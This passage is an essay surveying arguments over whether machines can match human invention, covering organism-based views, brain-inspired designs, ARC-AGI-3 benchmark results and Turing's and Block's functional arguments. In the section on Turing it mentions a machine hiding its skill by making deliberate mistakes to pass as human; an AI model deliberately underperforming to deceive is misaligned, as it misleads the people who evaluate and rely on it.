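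An obvious objection is that neural networks learn their own categories from data. Roli and colleagues reply that the designers choose the data, the form of the network and the score that training should maximise, so the categories are implicit from the start. But these choices fix the categories only in a very weak sense. A network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. Its designers have fixed those possibilities only as the alphabet fixes the set of possible novels, and they still don't know which categories the network will learn.

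The same reasoning casts doubt on human learning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from the 1970s onwards that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept. He thought that learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it, and that learners can only test hypotheses they can already express. He concluded that nearly all concepts are innate, even *carburettor*. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, point out that his reasoning applies to neural networks too, since training only selects among weights that were already possible.

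Rule and Piantadosi reject Fodor's conclusion, partly because real learners have limited time and memory. A child who has the concepts *cause*, *go* and *up* can in principle express *lift* as "cause to go up", but still has to put the parts together, which changes what the child can think in practice. If that counts as acquiring a new category, then a network that builds categories out of simpler ones should also count as acquiring new ones. Otherwise, people have fixed categories too, and premise 2 does not distinguish them from machines.

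Roli and colleagues could answer that people learn from the physical world, which does not come in predefined parts, but programs can exploit the physical world too. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used a program to design circuits on a reconfigurable chip. The program tried many random layouts, measured how well each performed a task, randomly changed the best ones and repeated the process. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), the resulting circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, the circuit worked less well.

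Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a similar case in 2002. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Their program instead found a radio receiver that picked up such a signal from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The program contained no information about radio or about using the tracks this way. *Evolution in Materio* explains, about related experiments, that this kind of search uses no knowledge of its material and only maximises a score.

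These were poor inventions. Thompson's circuit would have failed in a warmer room, and the radio was useless as an oscillator without a computer beside it. People had also chosen the goals. Still, the radio is a clear case of a new use for an object, one that was not on anyone's list of categories, and the algorithm found it with only a goal and feedback. The person mending the ceiling also relies on the physical properties of cork, including ones they have never thought about, which weakens the objection that the physical circuit, rather than the algorithm, supplied the novelty.

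### Whether the finder has to care

An engineer can design a good pump for a village she will never visit and a client whose aims she does not share. She has to be able to tell good pumps from bad ones, but it is not obvious that the pump has to matter to her own survival. In the coconut example, the robot could use a simple sensor to detect whether the shell had cracked.

Premises 3 and 4 can be combined only if "goal" means the same thing in both. If a goal is just a state that a system works towards, with feedback on its progress, premise 3 is plausible, because nobody can recognise a good solution without a standard. But premise 4 is then false, since a chess program has a goal in this sense. If a goal has to arise from a system's need to keep itself in existence, premise 4 is roughly true of today's machines. But then premise 3 needs evidence that a system with such needs can find uses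 that a system with only a target state and feedback cannot.

Roli and colleagues also argue that an algorithm's output depends entirely on its input, whereas an organism's actions arise partly from its own history and organisation. But if "input" means the question a trained network is answering, the network's output also depends on its weights, which were set by training. Two networks with different histories can therefore answer the same question differently.

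A more serious reply concerns how anyone comes to have a well-defined problem. Jaeger borrows a distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess has an astronomical number of positions, but it is a small world because the rules determine which moves are legal in each one. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and most problems are ill-defined. An organism there has to pick out what matters before it can solve a problem. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) call this ability *relevance realization* and argue that no algorithm can fully capture it.

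Part of Jaeger's case is that programs face an infinite regress. To search for what is relevant, a program needs a well-defined set of possibilities, but defining that set requires already having determined what is relevant. Organisms would face the same regress if nothing stopped it. In bacteria, evolution stopped it by killing off those that swam towards toxins. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger himself describes innate behaviour as a store of past trial and error. Training leaves a comparable store in a network's weights. Jaeger would point out that nothing is at stake for the network, but this does not show that it will miss what is relevant.

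Jaeger and colleagues describe how organisms realise relevance. An organism compares competing strategies to see which brings it closer to a goal, and switches when necessary. They say this process is much like natural selection. It also sounds like something a program could do, and Thompson's program did a simple version of it. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a program can't do it, because an organism's goals, possible actions and affordances keep changing one another. But a program can also revise its intermediate goals as it learns what it can do.

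A machine can't so easily choose its ultimate goal. People choose the score that a network's training maximises, and a good score for the wrong problem is worth little. An engineer trying to improve a village's pump might realise that the village needs a closer well instead, which would be more valuable than any pump. A program designed only to improve pumps would not look for that idea. One designed to reduce the hours that villagers spend fetching water could compare wells with pumps, so a machine with a broader standard can take on more of the choice of problem. It would still not have chosen that standard itself, but people did not choose to need water either.

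*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a related argument that hunger, pain and metabolism give meaning to an organism's situation. Adding sensors to a robot does not do the same, according to the paper, because they only deliver more symbols to a program. This may be a good reason to doubt that anything has meaning for the robot. Like Searle's argument, though, it matters for invention only if a machine without such meaning would produce worse inventions.

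### Organisms and machines on one scale

Some biologists reject the sharp line between organisms and machines. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) define intelligence as the ability to reach a fixed goal by different means, a definition they attribute to the psychologist William James. By this definition, cells can be intelligent, and machines may be too.

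Their examples come from laboratory experiments in which animals faced problems that evolution had not specifically prepared them for. Tadpoles with an eye on the tail can learn to use it, even though the eye connects to the spinal cord instead of the brain. Flatworms in a barium solution lose their heads, then change the activity of only a handful of genes and grow new heads that tolerate barium. In newts, eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a kidney tubule, but when experimenters make the cells enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form the tube.

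To compare such systems, Pezzulo and Levin use the *cognitive light cone*, the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar around it, while a person may work to stabilise food prices over the coming century. They add that every person began as a single egg cell and that embryologists have found no step at which a mind suddenly appears.

Gradual development can still produce a real difference between the two ends of the scale, as it does between a child and an adult. The experiments were also on cells, so they don't show what computers can do. But if having goals is a matter of degree, a defender of premise 4 has to explain why every machine must fall below the level that invention requires. Pezzulo and Levin think organisms are still better than machines at taking on entirely new kinds of problem, and they want engineers to borrow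 from biology, for example by building machines out of active parts that assemble and repair themselves.

### Whether the argument would rule out brains too

If the brain obeys physical laws that a computer can simulate, a simulated inventor would find the same kinds of new uses as a real one. Then either premises 1 and 2 are wrong, or they rule out invention by the real inventor too. Roli and colleagues avoid this dilemma by denying that an algorithm can do everything organisms do.

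Jaeger accepts that organisms obey the laws of physics. But he denies that this makes them computers, because Alan Turing's theory of computation described how a person calculates by rote, not how nature works. He also thinks that any model of an organism will leave something out, although scientists can always extend the model to include it. As with his objection to replacing neurons, the omission matters for invention only if the missing part produces good ideas.

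In *What is consciousness?*, Kauffman and Roli (2023) instead argue that no system that follows purely classical physics could find new uses either, so the mind must be partly quantum. This does not by itself put the mind beyond what computers can simulate, because an ordinary computer can in principle simulate a quantum system, though often very slowly. They therefore also discuss hypothetical "trans-Turing systems" that would go beyond familiar quantum computers.

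Carlos Gershenson had already answered an earlier version of Kauffman's proposal in *Are Minds Computable?* (2011). He agreed that Turing machines may not be enough for a mind but saw no need for quantum mechanics. He argued that the important difference is that minds interact with the world. Turing's machine starts with all its data, while a system that receives new input as it runs, as computers with sensors or an internet connection routinely do, can produce results that nobody could have worked out from its starting state.

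### Predictions

Jaeger expects machines to do well in small worlds, and accepts that they outperform people at chess, Go, complicated scheduling and very long mathematical proofs. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line of the Go board that players learn to make only on the third or fourth, and some people thought its operator had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who helped to build AlphaGo, as saying that the idea is now part of human knowledge of the game. Roli and colleagues would say that such moves are surprising but still follow from the rules, though so does every idea a human player has had. If inventions include ideas in games, the claim that only living things can invent is false even on Jaeger's account of what machines can do, and the dispute is about large worlds.

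If the view is right, machines should fail wherever a problem needs a new way of looking at it. Roli and colleagues give the example of a riddle solved by counting the closed loops in the shapes of the digits. An 8 has two, a 6 has one and a 1 has none. Anyone who treats the digits as numbers will find only a complicated rule. They make a similar claim about mathematics, writing that the insight is not algorithmic, and cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling through dark rooms until he found each light switch. This is compatible with Jaeger's concession about long proofs only if the machines' proofs contain no such insights. A machine proof with an idea that mathematicians consider new and illuminating would count heavily against the view.

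In the 2026 interview, Jaeger went further and said that AI cannot create conceptually new knowledge. He called this a consequence of how the machines are designed, not an empirical claim. But a counterexample could still disprove it. For a fair test, he would have to say in advance what counts as conceptually new. Otherwise he could always reply that a machine's idea was implicit in its data.

Roli and colleagues cite simulated evolution as support. In programs such as Tierra and Avida, digital creatures compete to reproduce, and some evolve into parasites, but the simulations tend to stall at a certain level of complexity. They attribute this to the creatures not being truly alive. The reason may equally be that the simulated worlds offer so little to work with. By contrast, Thompson's program worked with a real chip and found properties that its designer had not thought of.

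The authors also consider the objection that a good enough imitation might be indistinguishable from a living agent, which would make their argument irrelevant in practice. They reply that their theory explains more about organisms, including how they maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason to accept the theory as biology, but a machine whose inventions were as good as people's across the same range of problems would match human invention whether or not it was alive.

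A more modest version of the view, which is harder to dismiss, is that machines might solve almost any problem people set them and still be bad at finding problems worth solving. Researchers could test this by asking people and machines to propose research questions, then having experts judge the results years later without knowing whether a person or a machine proposed each question. Jaeger also predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Engineers could look for early evidence for this by building two robots with the same computing power and experience, but requiring only one to find its own energy and repair itself. If he is right, that robot should discover more new uses for the objects around it.

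## The view that a machine must compute as the brain does, whatever it is made of

Some people think a silicon machine could match human invention, but only if it copies how the brain organises its computing or how people think. They disagree about what it has to copy. Most think other designs would be too slow or would keep failing, not that they are impossible in principle.

### Parallel processing

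The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), disagreed with Searle and with most AI researchers of the time. Searle thought a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's in order to think. The Churchlands asked which powers it would need, since a brain also has the power to smell bad when it rots. Demanding all of them would be "like requiring that an artificial flying device lay eggs". They pointed to chips that Carver Mead's group had modelled on a cat's retina and a barn owl's inner ear. The chips responded to real light and sound much as the organs do, without any of the brain's chemicals.

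But the Churchlands also thought that most AI programs were organised wrongly, because they manipulated symbols one step at a time. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet these programs took far longer than an animal to recognise an object. The Churchlands argued that animals were faster because their brains work in parallel. The retina, for example, delivers almost a million signals at once, and the brain processes them together.

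Suppose a million inputs each connect to a million units, making a trillion connections. A processor that handles a billion connections a second, one after another, needs nearly 17 minutes. If all the connections work at the same time, handling them all takes no longer than handling one. Such a network also stores information across its connections, so losing a few does little harm. The Churchlands accepted that serial machines are better at other tasks, such as long chains of simple calculations. They thought only research could show how closely a machine has to resemble a brain.

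They were writing about conscious intelligence, but their reasons concern performance, so they apply to invention too. Their confidence in neural networks has held up well. Language models are neural networks, and they run on chips that do many multiplications at once. If that is all "brain-like" means, today's machines already qualify. More recent versions of the view have more specific requirements.

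### Causal models and learning from few examples

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes recognising patterns from building models of cause and effect. Suppose pumps with red handles break less often because the most careful manufacturer happens to paint its handles red. A system that only recognises patterns can use the colour to predict which pumps will last. An engineer who understands pumps also knows that painting the other handles red will not help. Inventors need this kind of knowledge because they have to predict the effects of changes nobody has made yet.

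Lake and colleagues think people learn such models from little experience because they start with useful assumptions. Infants expect objects to be solid and to go on existing, and they understand that people have goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can therefore work out which objects are worth having and which are dangerous. People also build new ideas from familiar parts, so someone who understands valves and pistons can soon understand an unfamiliar pump. And they learn how to learn, using earlier tasks to narrow the possibilities in a new one.

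However, Lake and colleagues do not claim that machines must work this way. They call AI research that ignores human thinking "perfectly reasonable". They wanted engineers to study people because people were then better than machines at many difficult tasks, including understanding language and recognising speech. That is a good reason to look for ideas in human psychology, but it weakens each time a machine matches people by a different method.

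### Analogy

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks that analogy is central to thought. He and Melanie Mitchell studied it with a program called Copycat, which solved puzzles about strings of letters. In one puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver must change *xyz* in the same way. Replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet does not work, because nothing comes after *z*. A neat answer is *wyz*. The string *abc* starts at the beginning of the alphabet and *xyz* finishes at the end, so one can treat them as mirror images and replace the first letter of *xyz* with the one before it. To find this answer, a solver has to change the rule as well as apply it.

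In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might even say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, thought that Deep Blue had disproved this even before it won a match against Kasparov. Deep Blue relied mainly on very fast search and could not answer a question as simple as whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about the value of stepping back from a problem, because Kasparov had won his 1996 match against Deep Blue by working out where the program was weak, although Deep Blue won the rematch a year later.

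Hofstadter eventually admitted that his guess was wrong, but the machine's success did not impress him. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he says that Deep Blue's play tells us nothing about how people play chess. This is a reasonable complaint from someone who wants to understand human thinking, but it does not concern how well the machine plays. His mistake is a warning to anyone who proposes that machines are missing an ingredient, because people may use a general ability for a task that a machine can do without it. Chess is a narrow task, though, and inventing across many fields may be different.

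### Memory modelled on the hippocampus

In *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, Park (2026) argues that language models lack *explicit memory*, which people use to recall facts and events. It depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and can store an event after a single experience. *Implicit memory*, which supports habits and skills such as cycling, builds up through repetition. Park thinks language models have only implicit memory, because training changes their weights slightly after each of a vast number of examples.

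In the hippocampus, an event activates a small set of cells, which keeps similar events separate. The connections between those cells then become stronger, so that part of the event is later enough to bring back the rest. Park describes this mathematically. For a simple example, suppose that an event activates units 2, 5 and 9 out of several thousand. The machine has a table A of connection strengths, which all start at zero. To store the event, it sets the strength to 1 for every pairing of these three units, including each unit with itself. If something later activates unit 2 alone, the input to any unit i is

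A(i, 2) × 1

This is 1 for units 2, 5 and 9, and 0 for the rest. The machine recovers the whole pattern by switching on the units with the highest input, after storing the pattern only once. Another table then turns the three units back into a full record of the event. Park lists eight requirements for such a memory, including that old connections weaken and that prediction errors are not the main cause of what it stores.

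Park says that people need explicit memory for long-term planning and logical reasoning, both of which are useful to inventors. Language models do so well without it, according to Park, because they are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and because their training adjusts every weight using information that no brain has the capacity to store. People have therefore never discovered how much implicit learning can do. But if so, the limits of implicit memory in people are a poor guide to its limits in machines. A machine can also record an event after one experience by writing it to a file, which works quite differently from a hippocampus.

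### Daydreaming

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), Gwern Branwen asks why no language model seemed to have made a major breakthrough, though the models knew more than any scientist. One possible reason is that their weights do not change as they work, which makes them like people with amnesia for new events. Branwen knows of nobody with that condition who produced a major new idea. Another possible reason is that language models think only when someone gives them a task, whereas people's minds wander and sometimes produce an idea about something else. Branwen connects mind-wandering with the default mode network, although the experiments with electric current left the network's contribution to creativity unclear.

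Branwen proposes a program that picks two items from its memory at random and asks a language model for an unexpected connection between them. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds good ideas to its memory, where they can be paired with other items. Nearly all the work is wasted. A memory of 10,000 items contains almost 50 million pairs, and each new idea adds at least 10,000 more. Branwen guesses that this "daydreaming tax" could make a system up to 20 times as expensive to run. The method works only if recognising a good idea is easier than producing one.

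Branwen offers this as an illustration and admits to not knowing how the brain does it. The puzzle has also changed since then. OpenAI mentions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Models may still miss connections that nobody thinks to ask about, and daydreaming might help with those. But if it does, engineers can add it with an ordinary program and a few prompts.

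### Beliefs that go beyond the evidence

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that inventors need theories that go beyond the available evidence, or even against it. They doubt that the mind is a computer, so they do not ask engineers to copy its computations. But they describe a way of thinking they believe machines lack, and they allow that future AI systems might acquire it.

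On many accounts of rationality, the strength of a belief should match the evidence for it. Felin and Holweg call this *data-belief symmetry*. They think language models cannot escape it, because the models learn to predict words from existing text. If a model had been trained in 1633 on everything written by then, most of the astronomy in its training data would have put the earth at the centre of the universe, so Felin and Holweg expect it would have rejected Galileo's view. They think it would have been more likely to accept astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in popular writings.

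Their main example of an inventor's belief is the Wright brothers' confidence in powered flight. The scientist Joseph LeConte had argued that people could never fly because no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in powered flight. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896. When Samuel Langley's machine failed in public in 1903, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wrights flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

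In May 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother Orville studied why earlier attempts had failed, and concluded that they had to solve the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To work on lift, they built a wind tunnel, measured wings of different shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. They also studied how birds held their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had looked at how much birds weighed. Felin and Holweg conclude that inventors learn from a theory which existing data matter and which new data they need to create.

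Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig drew a different lesson from the same story, writing in their textbook that artificial flight succeeded when the Wrights and others "stopped imitating birds" and learned about aerodynamics (quoted by Lake and colleagues). The Wrights did learn something about steering from birds, but they did not need feathers or flapping wings. The example therefore gives some support to studying the brain, but little to copying it in full.

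The Wright brothers' case is also weak evidence that inventors must believe more than the evidence supports. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a case where an unlikely belief turned out to be true, and that it is hard to tell such beliefs from delusions in advance. People who tried to build perpetual-motion machines also ignored the experts, and failed. The Wrights succeeded because they ran good experiments. Their belief may not have gone beyond the evidence, since Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before he died. A careful reader of his records could have concluded that controlled flight was difficult but possible.

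Nor does anyone have to believe an idea to test it. Suppose that an idea has a 1% chance of being right, success would be worth $1,000,000, and a test that would settle the matter costs $5,000. The expected gain from the test is

0.01 × $1,000,000 − $5,000 = $5,000

The test is worth running even though the idea is probably wrong. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by people's willingness to act on it, but that willingness also depends on what success would be worth. A machine whose beliefs matched the evidence exactly could still choose to build a wind tunnel if success would be valuable enough.

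The 1633 example also understates what a language model can do with a minority view. The model predicts words from the preceding text, so if it had been trained on Copernicus, it could continue an argument in his style even though most authors disagreed with him. Recognising that he was right would be harder, and would probably have required new observations, such as those Galileo made with his telescope.

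### Machines that run experiments

Felin and Holweg wrote that the AI systems helping scientists at the time did not form hypotheses or conduct experiments independently. Some systems now do much of this. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes one at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that combines language models and automated reasoning with a laboratory robot called Eve. It identified questions about brewer's yeast, recommended experiments and evaluated the results, and it made new discoveries with little human help.

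Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that laboratory tests have confirmed findings by several AI systems, but that evidence of these systems completing the whole cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is often anecdotal. Biological experiments are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer, whereas a computer can check many mathematical results at almost no cost. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to remain central to defining the problem.

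The yeast system shows that a machine can create new data to test a hypothesis, so machines are not confined to what people have already written. It is less clear that any such system has persisted with a theory that leading experts rejected until experiments proved it right, which is what Felin and Holweg most admire in the Wrights.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of simple video games that test some of these claims more precisely. The games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The games avoid language and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. The foundation tried each game on ten people and kept it only if at least two finished it.

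A player's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes:

score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed, and a is the number the machine needed. If a person needs 10 actions and a machine needs 20, the machine scores 25%. If the machine needs 100, it scores 1%, so a machine that tries everything scores almost nothing. A machine gets a small bonus for using fewer actions than the person, and later levels count for more.

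In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation argued that models, unlike people, could reason well only in fields they had enough knowledge of. It also thought that machines able to adapt efficiently enough for "paradigm-shifting innovation" were far off. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* showed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

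Better memory explains part of the improvement. The original set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest parts of long games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar effect for a later model, Astra, which scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes and 99.9% with OpenAI's tools for preserving its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing scores from different set-ups. These results support Park and Branwen on the importance of memory, but the models used saved reasoning and summaries and did not need a copy of the hippocampus.

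Astra also seems to have built something like the causal models that Lake and colleagues recommended. It invented a shorthand for the objects and rules in each game and used it to plan. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. This suggests that causal models may be useful, or even necessary, but engineers may not have to copy them from people. Astra's best run, however, cost about $340 a game, while the people who tested the games earned about $13 for each one they tried.

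The scores refute the claim that language models cannot learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. They do not show that the models think like people, since a different method could produce the same number of actions. They are also weak evidence about invention, because every game has fixed rules and a goal that its designer chose. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize suspected this with its earlier tests, after a Gemini model used the tests' colour code without being told it.

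### What would count for or against the view

If a machine must copy some feature of human thinking, then machines without that feature should stop getting better at invention, however much data and computing power they have. Adding it should produce a clear improvement with the same data and computing power. But it is hard to know whether a machine has the feature. If people say, for example, that a machine lacks causal models whenever it fails and has acquired them whenever it succeeds, no result can count against their view. They need a way to detect the feature without relying on the success it is supposed to explain.

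Park suggests training a model without any multiplication problems, then teaching it addition and the definition of multiplication. If it could multiply large numbers, this would be strong evidence of explicit memory. Researchers could test Branwen's idea by giving two copies of a model the same amount of computation and letting only one of them daydream. Experts would then judge the ideas from both without knowing which copy produced them.

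Researchers could test Felin and Holweg's claim by training a model only on texts from before 1900 and asking it how to find out whether powered flight was possible. The claim would gain support if the model simply repeated Kelvin's and LeConte's doubts, and lose support if it separated the problems of lift, propulsion and steering and proposed experiments on each. The strongest evidence against the view as a whole would be a machine that matched people across the full range of invention but showed none of these ingredients when researchers looked for them.

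## The view that any method will do if the results match

Many engineers see no reason to look for an ingredient that machines lack. If a machine's pumps, proofs and theories are as good as people's, they do not mind how it arrived at them. On this view, matching human invention requires only functional equivalence. Its defenders need just one affordable method quite unlike the brain's to work, not every method.

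### Turing's decision to judge machines by what they do

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if the questioner often guesses wrong. Only the answers count, so nobody penalises the machine for its looks, just as nobody would penalise a man "for losing in a race against an aeroplane".

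Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might think in a way "very different from what a man does" and lose the imitation game for that reason. He called this a strong objection, but said that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well anyway. So he meant success in the game to be sufficient for intelligence, but not necessary. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a machine could be cleverer than people and still fail to mimic them. Turing expected a good player to hide its skill at arithmetic by making deliberate mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

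Turing's imitation game is a poor test of invention because a machine may have to imitate human mistakes to pass, and such mistakes wouldn't improve an invention such as a pump. But Turing's reasons for ignoring the machine's material still apply. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer planned in the 1830s, would have run on wheels and cards, yet with enough time and storage it could have done whatever an electronic computer does. Turing concluded that brains and modern computers are only superficially similar in both using electricity. To find real similarities, he suggested looking for "mathematical analogies of function".

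Turing also answered an early argument that machines cannot invent. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Babbage's engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He thought people find this hard to believe because they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. But working out the consequences can take a long time, and the result can surprise even the programmer. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Surprise is not enough for invention, because a broken calculator can be surprising too. But Turing's reply undermines the idea that a result cannot be new if it follows from what someone put into the machine.

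### Endlessly many algorithms

There is a quick mathematical argument that no task requires one particular method. Let f(x) be any calculation. The following all give the same answer:

f(x) + 0

f(x) + 1 − 1

f(x) + 2 − 2

The list goes on forever, and each line is a different algorithm because it has different steps. So if one algorithm can do a task, infinitely many can.

This list proves very little, because every algorithm on it starts by running f. If f were the brain's method of inventing, the others would use it too, and then waste a little time. The important question is whether there is a substantially different algorithm that is practical to run.

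Some problems can clearly be solved by several methods. Turing mentions the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One method is to try 51, 52, 53 and so on, which reaches the answer, 81, at the 31st attempt, since (8 + 1)² = 81. Another is to pick numbers at random, which requires no record of the numbers already tried but takes 149 attempts on average. A third is to notice that the answer must itself be a square, which leaves only seven candidates, of which 81 is the second. To show that invention also has several good methods, somebody would have to find them, because algebra cannot settle the question.

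### Block's lookup table

If there are only finitely many possible questions, a machine can in principle use a very different method from a brain's, looking up good answers that someone wrote down in advance. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that could hold any hour-long typed conversation this way. Its programmers list every conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the questioner's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and it continues this way until the hour ends.

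Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", although it converses as well as a person. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

Nobody could build it. Suppose that there are only 10,000 (10⁴) possible words and that an exchange is 100 words long. The number of possible exchanges is

(10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

and the table needs an entry for each. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Leaving out the gibberish does not help much: if only one exchange in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, 10²⁰⁰ would remain. Block suggests using Basic English, which has 850 words, but that still allows about 10²⁹³ exchanges. He was not very worried about this, because he wanted to refute a claim about what intelligence *is*, and for that purpose the machine only has to be logically possible.

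If Block is right, good answers do not guarantee that an intelligent process produced them. (*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the way Block's machine uses language, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.) But his argument does not support the view that a machine must work like a brain. He imagines Martians who behave as people do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". He rules out looking answers up in a table and leaves other methods open.

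The table does not invent the new pump whose design it prints, because a programmer invented the pump before putting its design in the table. Judging machines by their results therefore requires checking that the results are new.

Block also describes a machine that calculates the movements of all the particles in a person's body, and so gives the replies that the person would give. Block thinks this machine is not intelligent. But if it simulated an engineer who thought of a new pump, it would produce a design that nobody had written down beforehand. So a machine could fail Block's standard for intelligence and still match human invention.

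A machine that fits on Earth and answers a wide range of questions well has to work out most of its answers from something far smaller than a table that lists them. A Harvard blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), makes the stronger claim that no machine could pass Turing's test by memorising. The table is an easy proof that another method exists, but nobody could build it, so defenders of functional equivalence need better examples.

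### Aeroplanes and birds

People who hold this view often point to aeroplanes. A bird flaps its wings both to stay up and to move forward. An aeroplane does these jobs separately, with fixed wings for lift and a propeller or jet engine for thrust. An airliner carries hundreds of people at about 900 kilometres an hour, far beyond what any bird can do.

However, birds and aeroplanes both stay up by pushing air downwards. The Wright brothers' wind tunnel was useful because the same physics applies to any wing. A machine can therefore ignore most details of the natural version, but it still has to meet the conditions the task imposes. No theory of invention specifies those conditions as well as aerodynamics does for flight. An inventor presumably needs some way to generate possibilities and some way to tell which are good, but this leaves a great deal open.

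Aircraft are worse than birds at many things. An airliner cannot land on a twig or chase an insect through a wood. Small drones can hover and avoid trees, but most run out of power in under an hour. The bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that weighs less than a kilogram, flies from Alaska to New Zealand without stopping, on stored fat. Birds also find their own fuel, heal their own injuries and make more birds. Whether engineers have matched birds depends on which abilities count, and the same is true of invention. A machine could design better antennas than anyone and still be very bad at noticing that a village needs a well.

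The analogy also cannot show that invention is like flight. People who doubted that machines could fly were proved wrong only when a machine flew.

### Natural selection as an inventor

Natural selection has produced many new and useful things without a brain. Organisms differ and pass on some of their differences, and those with helpful differences tend to leave more offspring. Over many generations, this has produced eyes, wings and many useful chemicals. A mould was making penicillin long before Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that it killed bacteria. The gene-editing tool CRISPR comes from a defence that bacteria evolved against viruses. If chemists had designed either of these, people would call it an invention.

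Selection works far better than guessing because it keeps partial successes. In the coconut example, feedback after every step cut the number of attempts from 10 billion to 500. In the same way, a patch of cells that can only tell light from dark is already useful to an animal, so evolution could turn it into an eye through many small improvements.

The inventions of natural selection are strong evidence against the claim that invention of any kind requires the chemistry of neurons. They are not evidence against Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, because natural selection works on living things that can die. Nor do they show that selection can match the whole range of human invention. Evolution has had more than three billion years, and radios and proofs about prime numbers appeared only after it had produced people to invent them.

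A computer can run the same process without living things. Turing suggested something like this for training machines. The machine's structure would correspond to an organism's genes, changes to the structure would correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement would replace natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

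### The evolved antenna on NASA's ST5 satellites

The circuits that Adrian Thompson's program evolved were curiosities, but a similar program designed an antenna that NASA used in space. The Space Technology 5 mission used three satellites, each about half a metre across, to measure how the sun's activity affects the earth's magnetic field. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, and work at two frequencies over a wide range of angles. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes the first version, and *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Linden, Hornby and colleagues, 2006) describes the one that flew.

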